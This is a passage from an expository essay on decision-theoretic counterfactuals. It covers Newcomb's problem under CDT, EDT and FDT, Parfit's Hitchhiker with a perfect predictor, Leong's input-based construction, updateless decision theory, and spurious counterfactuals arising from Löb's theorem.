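### Is the non-backtracking counterfactual inconsistent?

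Leong makes a more basic objection in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*. He calls CDT's counterfactuals *decision counterfactuals*. Suppose that you in fact betray your partner in a prisoner's dilemma, and we ask what would have happened if you had cooperated. In the decision counterfactual, you are the kind of person who betrays people until the moment of choice, when you "magically cooperate". Leong thinks this is inconsistent. In what he calls a *raw counterfactual*, we start from a causal model of the world and alter it in a way that keeps it consistent, so you cooperate because you were a cooperative person all along.

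He accepts that decision counterfactuals are useful as an approximation. Reconstructing a whole past takes a lot of work and usually makes no difference to the answer. It does make a difference in Newcomb's problem, because a different past self would have led to a different prediction.

When Sjölander replaces the equation for the act, the remaining equations still have a solution, so the altered model contains no contradiction. The new act conflicts only with the equation he removed, which explained why the agent acted as she did. A causal decision theorist can reply that deliberation needs this kind of local change to the model, because it represents Ana as treating her act as open and the rest of the world as given.

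The result isn't very strange if the predictor is 99% accurate, since Ana watched ten rounds in which someone's act didn't match the prediction. Leong's charge is much stronger if the predictor is perfect, because a mismatch would then contradict the description of the problem as well as the explanation of her act.

### The golf swing

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to show that some backtracking counterfactuals are true in Newcomb's problem because the agent is rational. In their version, the predictor is an oracle called Cassandra who interviews each player before the game. The argument goes roughly as follows:

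1. Cassandra's success is no accident. (If it were only luck, they would agree with taking both boxes.)
2. So there must be signs, at the time of the interview, of what the player will eventually do, and a causal process that leads from her state then to her choice.
3. If her choice is rational, her reasoning must be part of that process, and her beliefs, desires and decisions must largely cohere over time.
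4. So her psychological make-up influences both Cassandra's prediction and her own choice.
5. If she had chosen differently and still been rational, her make-up would have been different, and so would the prediction.

They conclude that a one-boxer who won the million would have got only $1,000 if she had taken both boxes. The argument for two-boxing assumes that what is in the box doesn't depend on the choice, and they deny this.

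Viger and colleagues draw an analogy with golf. Instructors insist on a good follow-through, although the ball has already left by then, because a golfer can't perform the first half of a good swing separately from the second. In the analogy, a golfer with a sore shoulder reasons that the follow-through is unnecessary if she has hit the ball well and won't help if she has hit it badly. She decides to stop swinging as soon as the ball is gone, and hits one bad shot after another. Viger and colleagues think that two-boxers make the same mistake by treating the last stage of a single process as a separate decision.

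The analogy works best for a decision made in advance. A golfer planning her swing should plan all of it, and CDT agrees, because the plan affects how she hits the ball. CDT also recommends committing to one-boxing before the interview, if possible. The disagreement is about a player who has already had the interview. She is more like a golfer whose ball is in the air and who finds that she can still stop her swing to spare her shoulder. Either she can stop, in which case stopping won't bring the ball down, or she can't, in which case stopping isn't one of her options.

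Viger and colleagues also object that the usual argument for two-boxing would apply equally to someone Cassandra never interviewed. Suppose a player falls ill just before the show and a friend takes her place. The friend's choice has nothing to do with what is in the box, so Viger and colleagues agree that the friend should take both boxes. But they think it is a mistake to give the same advice to a player Cassandra did interview, and they compare it to ignoring how the situation arose in the Monty Hall problem.

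The comparison is only partly right. EDT does distinguish the two players. If the friend thinks B is equally likely to be full or empty, one-boxing is worth $500,000 to her and two-boxing $501,000, whereas for the interviewed player the figures are $990,000 and $11,000. Under CDT, the players can also have different credences that B is full, but two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever their credence. In the Monty Hall problem with a fee for switching, by contrast, the best act depended on the credence. So a causal decision theorist can take the interview fully into account and still give both players the same advice.

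EDT's recommendation again depends on what the player believes about her past. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that Cassandra mistakenly used somebody else's interview, in which case B is as likely to be full as empty whatever she does. Then one-boxing has an expected value of $745,000 and two-boxing $256,000. She can work this out without knowing whose interview Cassandra used.

Another problem with the appeal to coherence is that it doesn't favour one-boxing. In the story that opens the paper, the player who takes both boxes and wins only $1,000 is a graduate student in philosophy. Her choice fits her training, her friends' opinions and everything she told Cassandra, so if rationality is a matter of coherence, she seems perfectly rational. Coherence can explain why the prediction and the choice match, but to support one-boxing, Viger and colleagues need the further principle that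 one should do whatever reliably gets the most money. Two-boxers reject this principle, at least when the reliable connection isn't an effect of the act.

A common cause also links the act to the bad outcome in the smoking lesion problem, but few people think one should give up smoking to avoid the lesion. One could try to distinguish the cases by saying that the lesion doesn't work through the smoker's reasons. Viger and colleagues note that other problems with common causes may also require treating the decision as a process, but they leave open when they do.

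They give one more argument, which they credit to Terence Horgan. If a committed one-boxer changes her mind at the last instant, either the prediction changes too and B is empty, or it stays the same and is wrong, which conflicts with Cassandra's record. But a record of 99% allows for one wrong prediction in a hundred. Like Leong's objection, the argument is decisive only against someone who imagines a perfect predictor being wrong.

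### If the laws of nature are deterministic

So far, it has seemed possible to keep the past exactly as it was and change only the act. If the laws of nature are deterministic, it isn't. The complete state of the world at any earlier time, together with the laws, then settles what Ana does, so a different act requires a different past or a broken law. Gallow presents the difficulty as a conflict between four claims that all seem true:

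1. If Ana had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been broken.
2. If Ana had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. If Ana had chosen differently, at least one thing that is actually true would have been false.
4. If two things would both have been true, so would anything that follows from them together.

The same laws and initial conditions together imply everything that actually happens. So if the first, second and fourth claims are true, everything would have been exactly as it is, which contradicts the third claim.

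According to David Lewis, if Ana had acted differently, the past would have been the same until shortly before the act, when a tiny "miracle" (a local violation of the actual laws) would have made her act differently. Cian Dorr holds that no law would have been violated and that the past would have differed all the way back, but only in microscopic detail.

On both accounts, Ana would still have watched a thousand rounds and counted ten mistakes if she had chosen otherwise. But Lewis allows some backtracking into the very recent past, so that the transition to the new act is smooth. If someone had whispered a crucial figure to Ana a second before she reached for the box, his account would not guarantee that she would have heard the same figure had she chosen otherwise.

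Arif Ahmed has used determinism to construct bets that CDT seems to get wrong. In Gallow's version of one of them, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever breaks them. Bet *a* pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet *b* pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. Obviously, you should take *a*. But suppose Lewis is right about counterfactuals. If you take *a*, you win $10, but if you had taken *b*, there would have been a miracle and you would have won $11. If you take *b*, you win $1, but if you had taken *a*, there would have been a miracle and you would have won nothing. Either way *b* is better, so CDT recommends it. A bet on the initial conditions raises a similar problem for Dorr's account.

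McNamara discusses another of Ahmed's betting problems, which shows how much depends on the choice of states. *H* is a proposition about the distant past, and you are almost certain that *L* states the laws of nature correctly. If *L* is true, the truth of *H* determines that you take the first bet, and its falsity determines that you take the second.

| | *H* is true | *H* is false |
|---|---|---|
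| First bet | win $1 | lose $10 |
| Second bet | win $10 | lose $1 |

The second bet is better by $9 in each column, and you can't affect the past, so CDT seems to recommend it. But you are almost certain that you will win $1 if you take the first bet and lose $1 if you take the second. Adam Elga thinks that anyone who two-boxes in Newcomb's problem is under pressure to take the second bet as well, since the argument is the same. McNamara finds that choice self-undermining. He points out that another table describes the situation just as accurately:

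| | *L* is true | *L* is false, *H* is true | *L* is false, *H* is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | win $1 | win $1 | lose $10 |
| Second bet | lose $1 | win $10 | lose $1 |

With this table, CDT recommends the first bet because you are almost certain that the first column is correct. Your beliefs and the payoffs are the same as before.

McNamara argues that what we should hold fixed depends on which question the situation makes salient. The answers to that question must be causally independent of the act, and each must be compatible with every act. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in box B, so CDT still recommends two-boxing. In Ahmed's bet, there are two candidate questions, and we need a further rule for cases where they lead to different recommendations.

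Gallow gives up the fourth claim instead. He uses a causal model with variables for which bet you take, whether there is a miracle, and how much you win. Your bet doesn't influence whether there is a miracle, so we hold that fixed, and *a* is the better bet. A second model holds the initial conditions fixed in the same way. But no model can contain the bet, the miracle and the initial conditions together. Gallow requires that a model's variables be able to take any combination of values, and the initial conditions and the absence of a miracle would together determine which bet you take.

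The blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* raises eleven objections. One is that Gallow's theory recommends betting that there is no miracle, and also betting on the actual initial conditions, but gives no verdict on a single bet that combines the two. Another involves laws that contain a parameter whose true value is 1. Suppose that if the parameter had been 0, the same initial conditions would have led to a history in which a certain war never happened and you bet that it never happened. Now take a model that includes the initial conditions and the general form of the laws, but not the parameter's value. If we hold these fixed, then if you had bet that the war never happened, it would never have happened.

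This objection is serious because the theory was supposed to keep the past independent of the act. Whether it does in a given case seems to depend on which facts the modeller includes.

### Drawing the choice as a diagram

Anyone drawing a causal diagram has to choose which counterfactual the agent should use, because the diagram doesn't settle that question. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli draw Newcomb's problem in three ways.

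| Diagram | Arrows |
|---|---|
| Bayesian network | decision → prediction; decision → payoff; prediction → payoff |
| Causal Bayesian network | predisposition → decision; predisposition → prediction; decision → payoff; prediction → payoff |
| Mechanised causal graph | decision rule → decision; decision rule → prediction mechanism; prediction mechanism → prediction; decision → payoff; prediction → payoff |

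In the first diagram, the arrow from the decision to the prediction represents only a statistical association. In the second, every arrow represents a causal influence, so the diagram needs a common cause, the agent's predisposition, to explain why the decision and the prediction usually match. The third replaces the predisposition with something more systematic. Each ordinary variable gets a *mechanism variable*, which determines how that variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of the decision is the agent's *decision rule*, which assigns an act to whatever she observes. The mechanism of the prediction depends on that rule. (The payoff has a mechanism too, but they leave it out because it plays no part in the analysis.)

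The decision theories correspond to different operations on the same diagram. EDT conditions on the decision. The decision is evidence about the rule, which is evidence about the prediction, so EDT recommends one-boxing. CDT intervenes on the decision, setting it to a chosen value and cutting the arrow from the rule to the decision. The prediction stays the same, so CDT recommends two-boxing. FDT intervenes on the rule, which changes both the decision and the prediction, so it recommends one-boxing.

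These interventions correspond to different experiments. To estimate what CDT needs, one could assign acts at random to similar people in the same situation, provided the predictor couldn't foresee the assignment. To estimate the effect of the rule, one would assign rules at random and let the predictor study the people who had received them. MacDermott and colleagues admit that FDT also needs a notion of changing what a piece of code outputs wherever it runs, and that nobody yet knows how to measure the effects of such a change.

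Intervening on the rule is close to Leong's raw counterfactual, because the agent who takes both boxes is now the kind of agent who does so. But it is still an intervention, because it replaces Ana's rule without changing the past that gave it to her. Her upbringing would have produced a one-boxer, yet she would be a two-boxer. The mismatch Leong objects to is still there, but it occurs earlier. To remove it completely under deterministic laws, we would have to change the initial conditions.

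The diagrams also show when a class of problems is well defined. In the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, the agent sees what the predictor did before she chooses, so MacDermott and colleagues add an arrow from the prediction to the decision. Some authors say that the predictor fills B if and only if it predicts that she will take only B. But an agent could have the rule of taking only B if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. Whatever the predictor does, she proves it wrong, so it can't be highly accurate. The diagram would also need an arrow from the decision to the prediction, which would create a cycle, and these diagrams don't allow cycles.

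One response is to ban agents with such rules. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to make the prediction depend on the agent's *rule* instead of her decision. The predictor then fills B if and only if it predicts that she would take only B *upon seeing it full*. It can make this prediction even if she will never see a full box. This removes the cycle, so one can stipulate any accuracy for the predictor and any response by the agent without contradiction. The original problem wasn't specific to causation, because the contrarian agent would also falsify a purely statistical claim that B is full in 99% of cases where people take only B and empty in 99% of cases where they take both.

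Sjölander finds a different circularity in EDT. An agent who follows EDT chooses an act by looking at the average payoff among people who do that act. But if everyone in the population chooses this way, there are no such averages until they have all acted. His solution is for the agent to use her own *estimate* of the average, which exists before she acts, helps to cause her act, and may later turn out to match the facts. CDT doesn't have this difficulty, because the payoff she would get if her act were set to a given value is well defined before anything has determined her act. It remains defined afterwards, and for the act she does, it is her actual payoff.

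Michael Dummett, whom Viger and colleagues quote, thinks the timing matters in another way. After taking one box, he might be entitled to say that he would have got more by taking both, but he regards this as a remark about how we use counterfactuals. Before choosing, he would be a fool to disregard the high probability that he will get only the small sum if he takes both. On this view, a non-backtracking counterfactual can be true and still be the wrong guide to action.

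### Where the agent's learning would go

In MacDermott and colleagues' diagram of the standard problem, the agent observes nothing. Ana's thousand rounds appear only indirectly, in the probabilities that make the predictor 99% accurate. To include what she learned, we could add an *observation node* with an arrow to her decision, like the arrow from the prediction in the transparent version. In Sjölander's model, the arrow would go to M, the variable for her beliefs, which affects her act.

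With the node in place, we can ask three different questions about what would have happened:

| What we change | What she learned | Her decision rule | The prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her act | same | same | same |
| Her decision rule | same | different | may differ |
| What she learned | different | may differ | may differ, if the predictor used it or it affected her rule |

Sjölander's method suggests when we may leave the node out. His error terms, which cover whatever the model leaves unexplained, must be statistically independent of one another, so any common cause of two variables must appear explicitly in the model. What Ana learned can therefore stay in the error term for her beliefs as long as it affects nothing else. If it also affects the prediction, the model must include it, perhaps among the background factors that the predictor uses.

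For example, suppose a coin toss sends each participant to one of two lectures, one recommending taking only B and the other recommending taking both. Nine in ten people follow their lecturer's recommendation. The predictor's only information about them is an attendance list that is right nine times in ten, and it predicts that each person will follow the lecture listed for them. Its predictions are then correct 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

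If we leave out the lectures, this is an ordinary Newcomb problem with an 82% accurate predictor. EDT values one-boxing at $820,000 and two-boxing at $181,000. This is also the right calculation for a participant who knows how the predictor works but has forgotten which lecture she went to. But if she remembers that her lecturer recommended one-boxing, her credence that B is full should be 0.9 whatever she does, because the list is the predictor's only source of information. One-boxing is then worth $900,000 and two-boxing $901,000. If she remembers the other lecture, the figures are $100,000 and $101,000. EDT recommends two-boxing in both cases.

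A defender of present beliefs can accept all of this, since the participants have different credences about the box given each act. But the memory also affects which counterfactuals a participant can use. Someone who remembers the one-boxing lecture might reason that if she took both boxes, she would probably have gone to the other lecture, and B would probably be empty. An observer comparing participants can reasonably use this backtracking counterfactual, but for her it means supposing that something she remembers didn't happen. If the description leaves out the lectures, she could reason this way without noticing that she had set aside part of her evidence.

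## What would an agent do in a situation it could never reach?

A hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He offers to take her to town if she will pay him when they arrive. He can't make her pay once they are there, but he is very good at telling whether people mean what they say, and he leaves behind anyone he thinks won't pay. If she reaches town, should she pay? This problem is called *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, after the philosopher Derek Parfit.

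Yudkowsky and Soares set the fare at $1,000, the harm of staying in the desert at the equivalent of losing $1,000,000, and the driver's accuracy at 99%. A CDT agent who has reached town keeps her money because she is already safe and paying would gain her nothing. An EDT agent also keeps hers because, given that she is in town, learning that she was $1,000 poorer would be bad news. Both know in the desert that they wouldn't pay, so neither can honestly promise to. An FDT agent pays. If the driver is equally accurate about everyone, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average (0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000), and people who wouldn't lose $990,000.

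Now suppose the driver is a perfect predictor. Most contributors to the forum LessWrong agree that the hitchhiker ought to pay him, but Leong notes in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* that the problem is surprisingly hard to define. A hitchhiker who never pays never gets a lift. The driver leaves her behind because of what she would do in town, but she could never be in town, so it is unclear what he is predicting.

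Assuming that she is in town anyway leads to a contradiction, as it did with the perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem. The driver takes only people who will pay, so she isn't in town. But by assumption she is in town, so either she is in town or she pays him a million dollars. Since she isn't in town, she pays him a million dollars. The same steps prove that she pays him nothing.

Standard philosophical accounts of counterfactuals don't help the driver. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* explains that on the orthodox view, every counterfactual that supposes something impossible is true. If whales couldn't have been fish, it is true both that they would behave differently if they were fish and that they would behave the same. Williamson defends this view, and thinks that some of these claims look false only because we judge them by a fallible rule of thumb. He may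 be right, but being told both that the hitchhiker would pay and that she wouldn't doesn't help the driver decide whether to stop.

The hitchhiker's case is less extreme than the whales, because accepting a lift and then refusing to pay is possible in general, and with this driver it is impossible only for certain people. In *A Short Note on UDT*, Leong calls a situation *conditionally consistent* if some agents can be in it and others can't. An agent who can be in it is *compatible* with it. Being in town is conditionally consistent because someone who always pays is compatible with it and someone who never pays isn't.

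### A driver who is occasionally wrong

One way to avoid the contradiction is to let the driver make mistakes. Leong imagines drawing a random number from 1 to 10,000. If it is 1, the driver gives the hitchhiker a lift whatever she is like, and otherwise he predicts perfectly. Even if the number is 120, we can easily imagine that it had been 1. Then a hitchhiker who never pays would be in town, and we could ask what she would do there. So perhaps we could handle a perfect driver by pretending that he has a tiny chance of being wrong.

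Leong objects that an agent may understandably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from a fallible one, however rarely the fallible one errs. Suppose a hitchhiker pays fallible drivers out of gratitude, because they took a risk in trusting her, but feels she owes nothing to a driver who predicts perfectly, because he took no risk. If the perfect predictor based his prediction on what she would do if he were slightly fallible, he would conclude that she would pay. He would take her to town, where she would keep her money, so he would not be a perfect predictor.

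Her policy is hard to justify by its average results. Leong sets the fare at 50 and the loss from being left in the desert at 1,000,000. With a driver who makes one error in 10,000 predictions, someone who always pays loses 50, while someone who never pays loses 999,900 on average. These figures give little reason for anyone to reverse their choice when the error rate falls from one in 10,000 to zero. But the driver has to predict what people will do, including those whose reasons are poor.

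Another proposal is that the driver predicts whether it would be logically coherent for the hitchhiker to be in town. Since he takes only people who pay, he can assume she will pay if her being there is coherent. But this doesn't explain what about her would make it incoherent. She might try to commit herself to not paying in town, but if town is an impossible situation for her, it is unclear what she has committed herself to. All contradictory situations are logically equivalent, so a plan for one of them seems to be a plan for all of them.

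### Inputs instead of situations

Leong's solution is to include the agent's observations in the model. He starts with three of what he calls *world models with holes* and labels each with a number. Each is a collection of facts about the world that leaves out how the hitchhiker makes decisions.

| Label | Time and place | Driver's prediction | Her act in town | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
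| 1 | At the start, in the desert | depends on her | none yet | 0 |
| 2 | Later, in town | she pays | depends on her | 0 or −50 |
| 3 | Later, in the desert | she doesn't pay | none | −1,000,000 |

The holes are the entries that depend on the agent. We can fill them in only when we know what kind of agent she is, and some agents don't fit some of the models.

In each world model, the agent would receive at least one observation sequence. All three sequences begin with the statement of the problem, as if an oracle had told her the rules, followed by the observation that she is in the desert at the start. The first sequence ends there. The second, *o₂*, adds the observation that it is later and she is in town, and the third adds the observation that it is later and she is still in the desert.

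A *fact-derivation algorithm*, *f*, takes an observation sequence and returns a label for the world the agent is in, instead of a world model. For example, *f*(*o₂*) = 2. Every agent has the same *f*. A *decision algorithm*, *d*, takes a label and returns an act.

Labels are useful even when the world models themselves are available, because an agent who knows that she never pays can't form a consistent model of herself in town with this driver. If her decision algorithm needed such a model as its input, we would face the original problem again. The number 2 isn't contradictory, so her algorithm can return an act for it whether or not she could ever be in the world it stands for.

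We can now say what a perfect driver predicts. He predicts *d*(*f*(*o₂*)), which is the output of the hitchhiker's decision algorithm when its input is the label for town. Leong considers two decision algorithms:

- **Always Pay.** The fact-derivation algorithm turns *o₂* into 2, and for 2 the decision algorithm returns "pay". The driver therefore takes her to town. There she really does observe *o₂*, gets the label 2 again, pays, and loses 50.
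- **Never Pay.** The fact-derivation algorithm again turns *o₂* into 2, but for 2 the decision algorithm returns "don't pay". The driver therefore leaves her. She observes that she is still in the desert, and loses 1,000,000.

Never Pay stays in the desert because of how she would respond to the label 2, although she never receives that label. If she did observe *o₂*, she would conclude that something impossible had happened. But her model of the world could be wrong, and she would still have to do something. Her commitment not to pay in town therefore has a clear meaning, as a commitment to respond in a certain way to a certain series of observations.

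Leong concludes that asking what an agent would do in an impossible situation is meaningless, but that asking what it would do given an input representing such a situation is meaningful. "Meaningless" is perhaps too strong, because he has just provided a way to answer the question. He makes a related distinction in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, replying to a reader who suggests that the purpose of decisions is to make bad outcomes inconsistent. He says that people can't make their present situation inconsistent, since they are in it, but can write a program that could never be in that situation.

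The construction resembles MacDermott and colleagues' proposal that the predictor should respond to the agent's decision rule instead of her act. It adds an account of the rule's input, which involves the agent's epistemic history. Leong thinks the same method might extend to suppositions such as "the thousandth digit of pi is even", since one can give an agent that statement as an input even if it is false. He admits that this offers few hints about how to solve such problems in general.

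### Two ways to learn that one is in town

Leong notes that several observation sequences might lead to the same world model. He says that we then need to define the world more precisely and include details of the observations in it. Those details may affect what the driver should predict about an agent in a situation she can't reach, even if they seem irrelevant to ordinary decision theory.

Suppose Erin pays if she learns she is in town by reading the sign at the town limits, but not if the driver tells her. She has no doubt about where she is in either case, but she dislikes being told. What would Erin do in town?

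We can't say what she would do until we know how she would find out that she was there. Leong's *o₂* omits this, since it contains only the observation that she is in town. We need to replace it with two sequences, one that ends with the sign and one that ends with the driver's announcement. If *f* gives both of them the label 2, Erin's decision algorithm has to return the same act for both, since a function can't have two outputs for one input. The model then excludes Erin as a possible agent, rather than making a false prediction about her.

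If *f* gives the two sequences different labels, say 2S for the sign and 2D for the driver, Erin's algorithm can return "pay" for 2S and "don't pay" for 2D. But her fate now depends on the driver's habits:

| How passengers learn that they are in town | What a perfect driver does with Erin | Erin's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always from the sign | takes her | −50 |
| Always from the driver | leaves her | −1,000,000 |
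| From either, by a coin toss that the driver foresees | takes her half the time | −500,025 |

In the last row, Erin pays 50 half the time and stays in the desert the other half. If the driver can't foresee the coin toss, he can't predict her act perfectly, though he can still know her policy perfectly. Her loss then depends on his rule for giving lifts. If he takes anyone who would pay on at least one route, Erin always gets a lift and pays half the time, so she loses 25 on average, which is better than Always Pay's loss of 50. If he takes only people who would pay on both routes, she loses 1,000,000. The ordinary description of the problem, which specifies only a perfect predictor, doesn't distinguish these cases.

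For Always Pay and Never Pay, the description doesn't need to include how the agent learned its information. Each responds the same way to the sign and the announcement, so Always Pay loses 50 and Never Pay loses 1,000,000 in every version. This may be why the omission is easy to miss. A description can safely treat two ways of learning the same information as one if every agent we want to compare would act the same way after both, but we have to consider them separately to check this.

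Erin's case also shows why the details can matter most in a situation she never reaches. If the driver always announces the town, he never takes Erin there, so she never hears the announcement. She stays in the desert because of how she would respond to it, but a record of everything she ever observes and does would not contain that response.

A defender of present beliefs has two good replies. The first is that Erin, once she is in town, remembers how she learned where she was, so her epistemic state differs between the two cases. The second draws on Demski's *Understanding Trust*, which defines a policy as a map from observations to acts and counts any memory as part of the observation. If the sign and the announcement left exactly the same traces in Erin's mind, no such policy could treat them differently. So the description needs only the part of her past that she could still respond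 to.

The other reply is that Erin is being silly. She is equally sure in both cases that she is in town and that paying would cost her 50, so the argument that present credences screen off history applies. Whichever theory she follows, it ranks her acts the same way after the sign as after the announcement. That seems right as advice to Erin, but the driver has to predict what she will do, and her credences about the money are not enough for that if she also responds to something else.

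### What updateless decision theory already contained

We could avoid the problem of choosing labels by giving every observation sequence its own label. Then Erin would be a possible agent, and so would one who paid only on rainy days. But the labels would be unnecessary, since the decision algorithm could act on the observation sequences directly.

That is roughly what happens in *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in forum posts from 2009 onwards. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, describes Dai's original version. For each policy it might follow, the agent works out the expected utility of the world given that its own algorithm always follows that policy, and then it chooses the best. (Whether an agent should choose in this way is a separate question from what its policies take as inputs.)

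In an update to his post, Leong wrote that he had reread the description of UDT and realised that it already used something very like his technique. He concluded that his main contribution was to examine a part of UDT that people normally pass over. One difference is that UDT's "mathematical intuition function" takes an input and returns a probability distribution over the ways the world might unfold, while Leong's algorithm returns a single label. He thinks his version makes it clearer that a UDT policy includes responses to observations that it would be contradictory for the agent to make.

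In *A Short Note on UDT*, Leong emphasises that UDT maps inputs, not situations, to outputs. The distinction makes no difference for a compatible agent, because her response to the input is what she does in the situation. An incompatible agent is never in the situation, and her response to the input can explain why. The forum's reference entry *Perfect Predictor* gives the same account, but Leong created that entry, so it is not independent support.

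The explanation doesn't work for every kind of exclusion. Leong notes that a predictor might put only agents with particular source code in a situation, regardless of how they would respond. For instance, a driver might refuse everyone whose program was written on a Tuesday. We could still ask how such a person would respond to the town's sign, but her answer wouldn't be why she is in the desert. Leong says that UDT isn't designed for these problems.

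A commenter on *A Short Note on UDT* objects that treating observations only as an index for looking up acts loses useful understanding, because what we observe might be real. Leong replies that he treats them this way only for incompatible agents, and that the index is hardly arbitrary. Any compatible agent who receives these observations concludes that she is in town, so it is reasonable to use them to represent being in town when we ask what Never Pay would do there.

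This works well when only one observation sequence leads to town. With two, Always Pay concludes that she is in town from either the sign or the driver's announcement, so both sequences represent the situation equally well. We can learn from her interpretation which inputs mean that the agent is in town, but only the information protocol can determine which of them to use for Erin.

The same commenter thinks that people usually understand the problem differently, with the desert and the town as separate scenes, so that we can always consider an agent in town, whatever happened in the desert. She might even remember the driver deciding not to take her there. That is impossible, but we can still find the agent in the scene and ask what depends on her choice. Leong answers that an agent who realised that her situation was impossible would need a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction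 doesn't imply everything. There are probably several such logics, and not every agent can use one, but every agent does something when it receives an input, even if it only crashes.

### Spurious counterfactuals

Leong also notes that the forum user cousin_it (Vladimir Slepnev) had discussed the problem many years earlier and found a further difficulty. An agent that reasons by logical proof can run into *spurious counterfactuals* when a situation is inconsistent. The forum entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* describes these as evaluations that make an act look worse than it is and that the agent can prove only because they are self-fulfilling.

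Benson-Tilsen gives an example based on a model of Slepnev's. An agent can take $5 or $10. It knows its own program and how the world works, and it looks for proofs of statements like "if I take this amount, I get that much". It then takes the amount with the better proven result. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if the agent could prove that it won't take the $10, it could also prove "if I take the $10, I get $0".

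It seems that the agent couldn't prove what it will do before it has compared the two options. But a result in logic called Löb's theorem makes this possible. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can prove S itself. The agent's reasoning goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that I take the $5.
2. Then there is a proof that I don't take the $10, and so there is also a proof that if I take the $10, I get $0.
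3. I will find that proof before I find one that says I get $10. So I will compare $5 with $0, and take the $5.
4. So if there is a proof that I take the $5, I take the $5.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that I take the $5.

The agent therefore takes the $5. It hasn't proved anything false, because in logic "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true of any agent that doesn't take the $10. Its mistake was to use that statement to predict what would happen if it took the $10.

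The third step requires the agent to know the order in which it will find proofs. Without such a restriction, it could prove in the same way that it takes the $10, which would be a contradiction. But even a sensible search order can lead to the wrong choice. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev considers a world in which working out the result of the better act takes a long calculation. A spurious proof may be much shorter than a non-spurious one because it can skip this calculation. An agent that started with whichever acts seemed likely to have short proofs could then find the spurious proof first and choose the worse act.

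Benson-Tilsen credits Vladimir Nesov with one remedy, known as "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action, and if it can, it takes that action immediately. As long as its proofs are sound, it will never find such a proof, because finding one would make the conclusion false. Benson-Tilsen shows that for a simple class of agents that know their search order, this is the only search strategy that guarantees the best result. He doesn't find it wholly satisfactory, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong calls such methods tricks that let an agent act as if it had forgotten something it still knows.

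Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. To evaluate taking the $10, an agent that is certain it won't take it has to condition on something with probability zero, and EDT's formula gives no value in that case, as we saw with Ana and Dana.

In the hitchhiker problem, the risk of a spurious result depends on who is evaluating the hitchhiker. The driver can find out what Never Pay does with the label 2 by running her decision algorithm on it. He doesn't have to assume that she is in town, so he can't derive a spurious result from that false assumption. Someone comparing Always Pay with Never Pay from outside is equally safe. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent could get correct evaluations the same way, by searching for proofs about each possible policy instead of proofs about itself. He studies the harder case, where the agent searches for proofs about itself, because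 he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction.

The hitchhiker herself faces that harder case when she asks what would happen if *her own* algorithm returned "pay" for the label 2. If she can prove that it returns "don't pay", her supposition contradicts a mathematical fact, and any conclusion follows from it. Soares and Fallenstein try to make sense of such suppositions in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, using graphical models in one attempt and a search for proofs in the other. Leong's construction makes the driver's prediction well defined, but it doesn't give the hitchhiker a way to reason about a different output from her own algorithm.

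### Is the driver's prediction another copy of the agent?

A commenter on Leong's original post argues that perfect predictors were never a problem. A perfect prediction of the hitchhiker is equivalent to the hitchhiker, so we can treat it as another place where she is located. We cut her out of every place in the world that contains her, including the driver's head, and then put the same act into every hole this leaves. If the act is "pay", the driver predicts that she pays and takes her to town. If it is "don't pay", he leaves her. Neither case involves a contradiction, because the description no longer includes the agent whose nature conflicted with the act.

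The commenter admits the hard part is finding the holes. Suppose the hitchhiker's answer to the driver is "No". In a purely logical sense, she is then equivalent to every other "No" in the world, including one a stranger has written on a piece of paper. If we cut out everything equivalent to her and put in "Yes", we also change what the stranger wrote. Like the spurious counterfactual, this treats a coincidence as a consequence of her choice. Predictors too weak to model her fully are also a problem, because it is unclear whether they contain her at all.

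Leong objects that this method gives the right answer without explaining which feature of a real hitchhiker prevents her from getting the lift. He thinks the feature is how she would respond to an input. It can't be anything she does in town, because she never gets there.

Erin's case supports him on this point. We can't represent her by putting a single act into every hole, for the same reason that we couldn't use a single label for town. The commenter fills the holes with a policy instead of an act, which allows for agents who respond to observations. But then each hole must come with the observations that the agent receives there. If the driver imagines Erin reading the sign, the copy of her in his head pays, and he takes her to town. If he then announces that they have arrived, the real Erin doesn't pay. Both follow the same policy, so his model of her was correct, but his prediction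 was wrong because he gave the model the wrong input.

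## What can still vary once the agent has seen a full box?

If box B is transparent, an agent in Newcomb's problem is in much the same position as the hitchhiker in town. She can see a million dollars in B before she chooses, and she knows the predictor put it there because it expected her to leave the $1,000 in box A. The entry *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* in the online reference work Arbital uses the rule that MacDermott and colleagues preferred: the predictor fills B if and only if it predicts that she will take only B when she sees it is full.

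An agent's policy has to cover both a full box and an empty one. With a perfect predictor, the four possible policies work out as follows:

| On seeing B full | On seeing B empty | What she sees | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes only B | takes only B | full | $1,000,000 |
| takes only B | takes both | full | $1,000,000 |
| takes both | takes only B | empty | $0 |
| takes both | takes both | empty | $1,000 |

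Anyone who would take both boxes on seeing B full finds B empty, so nobody gets $1,001,000. The contrarian, who follows the third policy, sees that B is empty, takes only B, and leaves with nothing.

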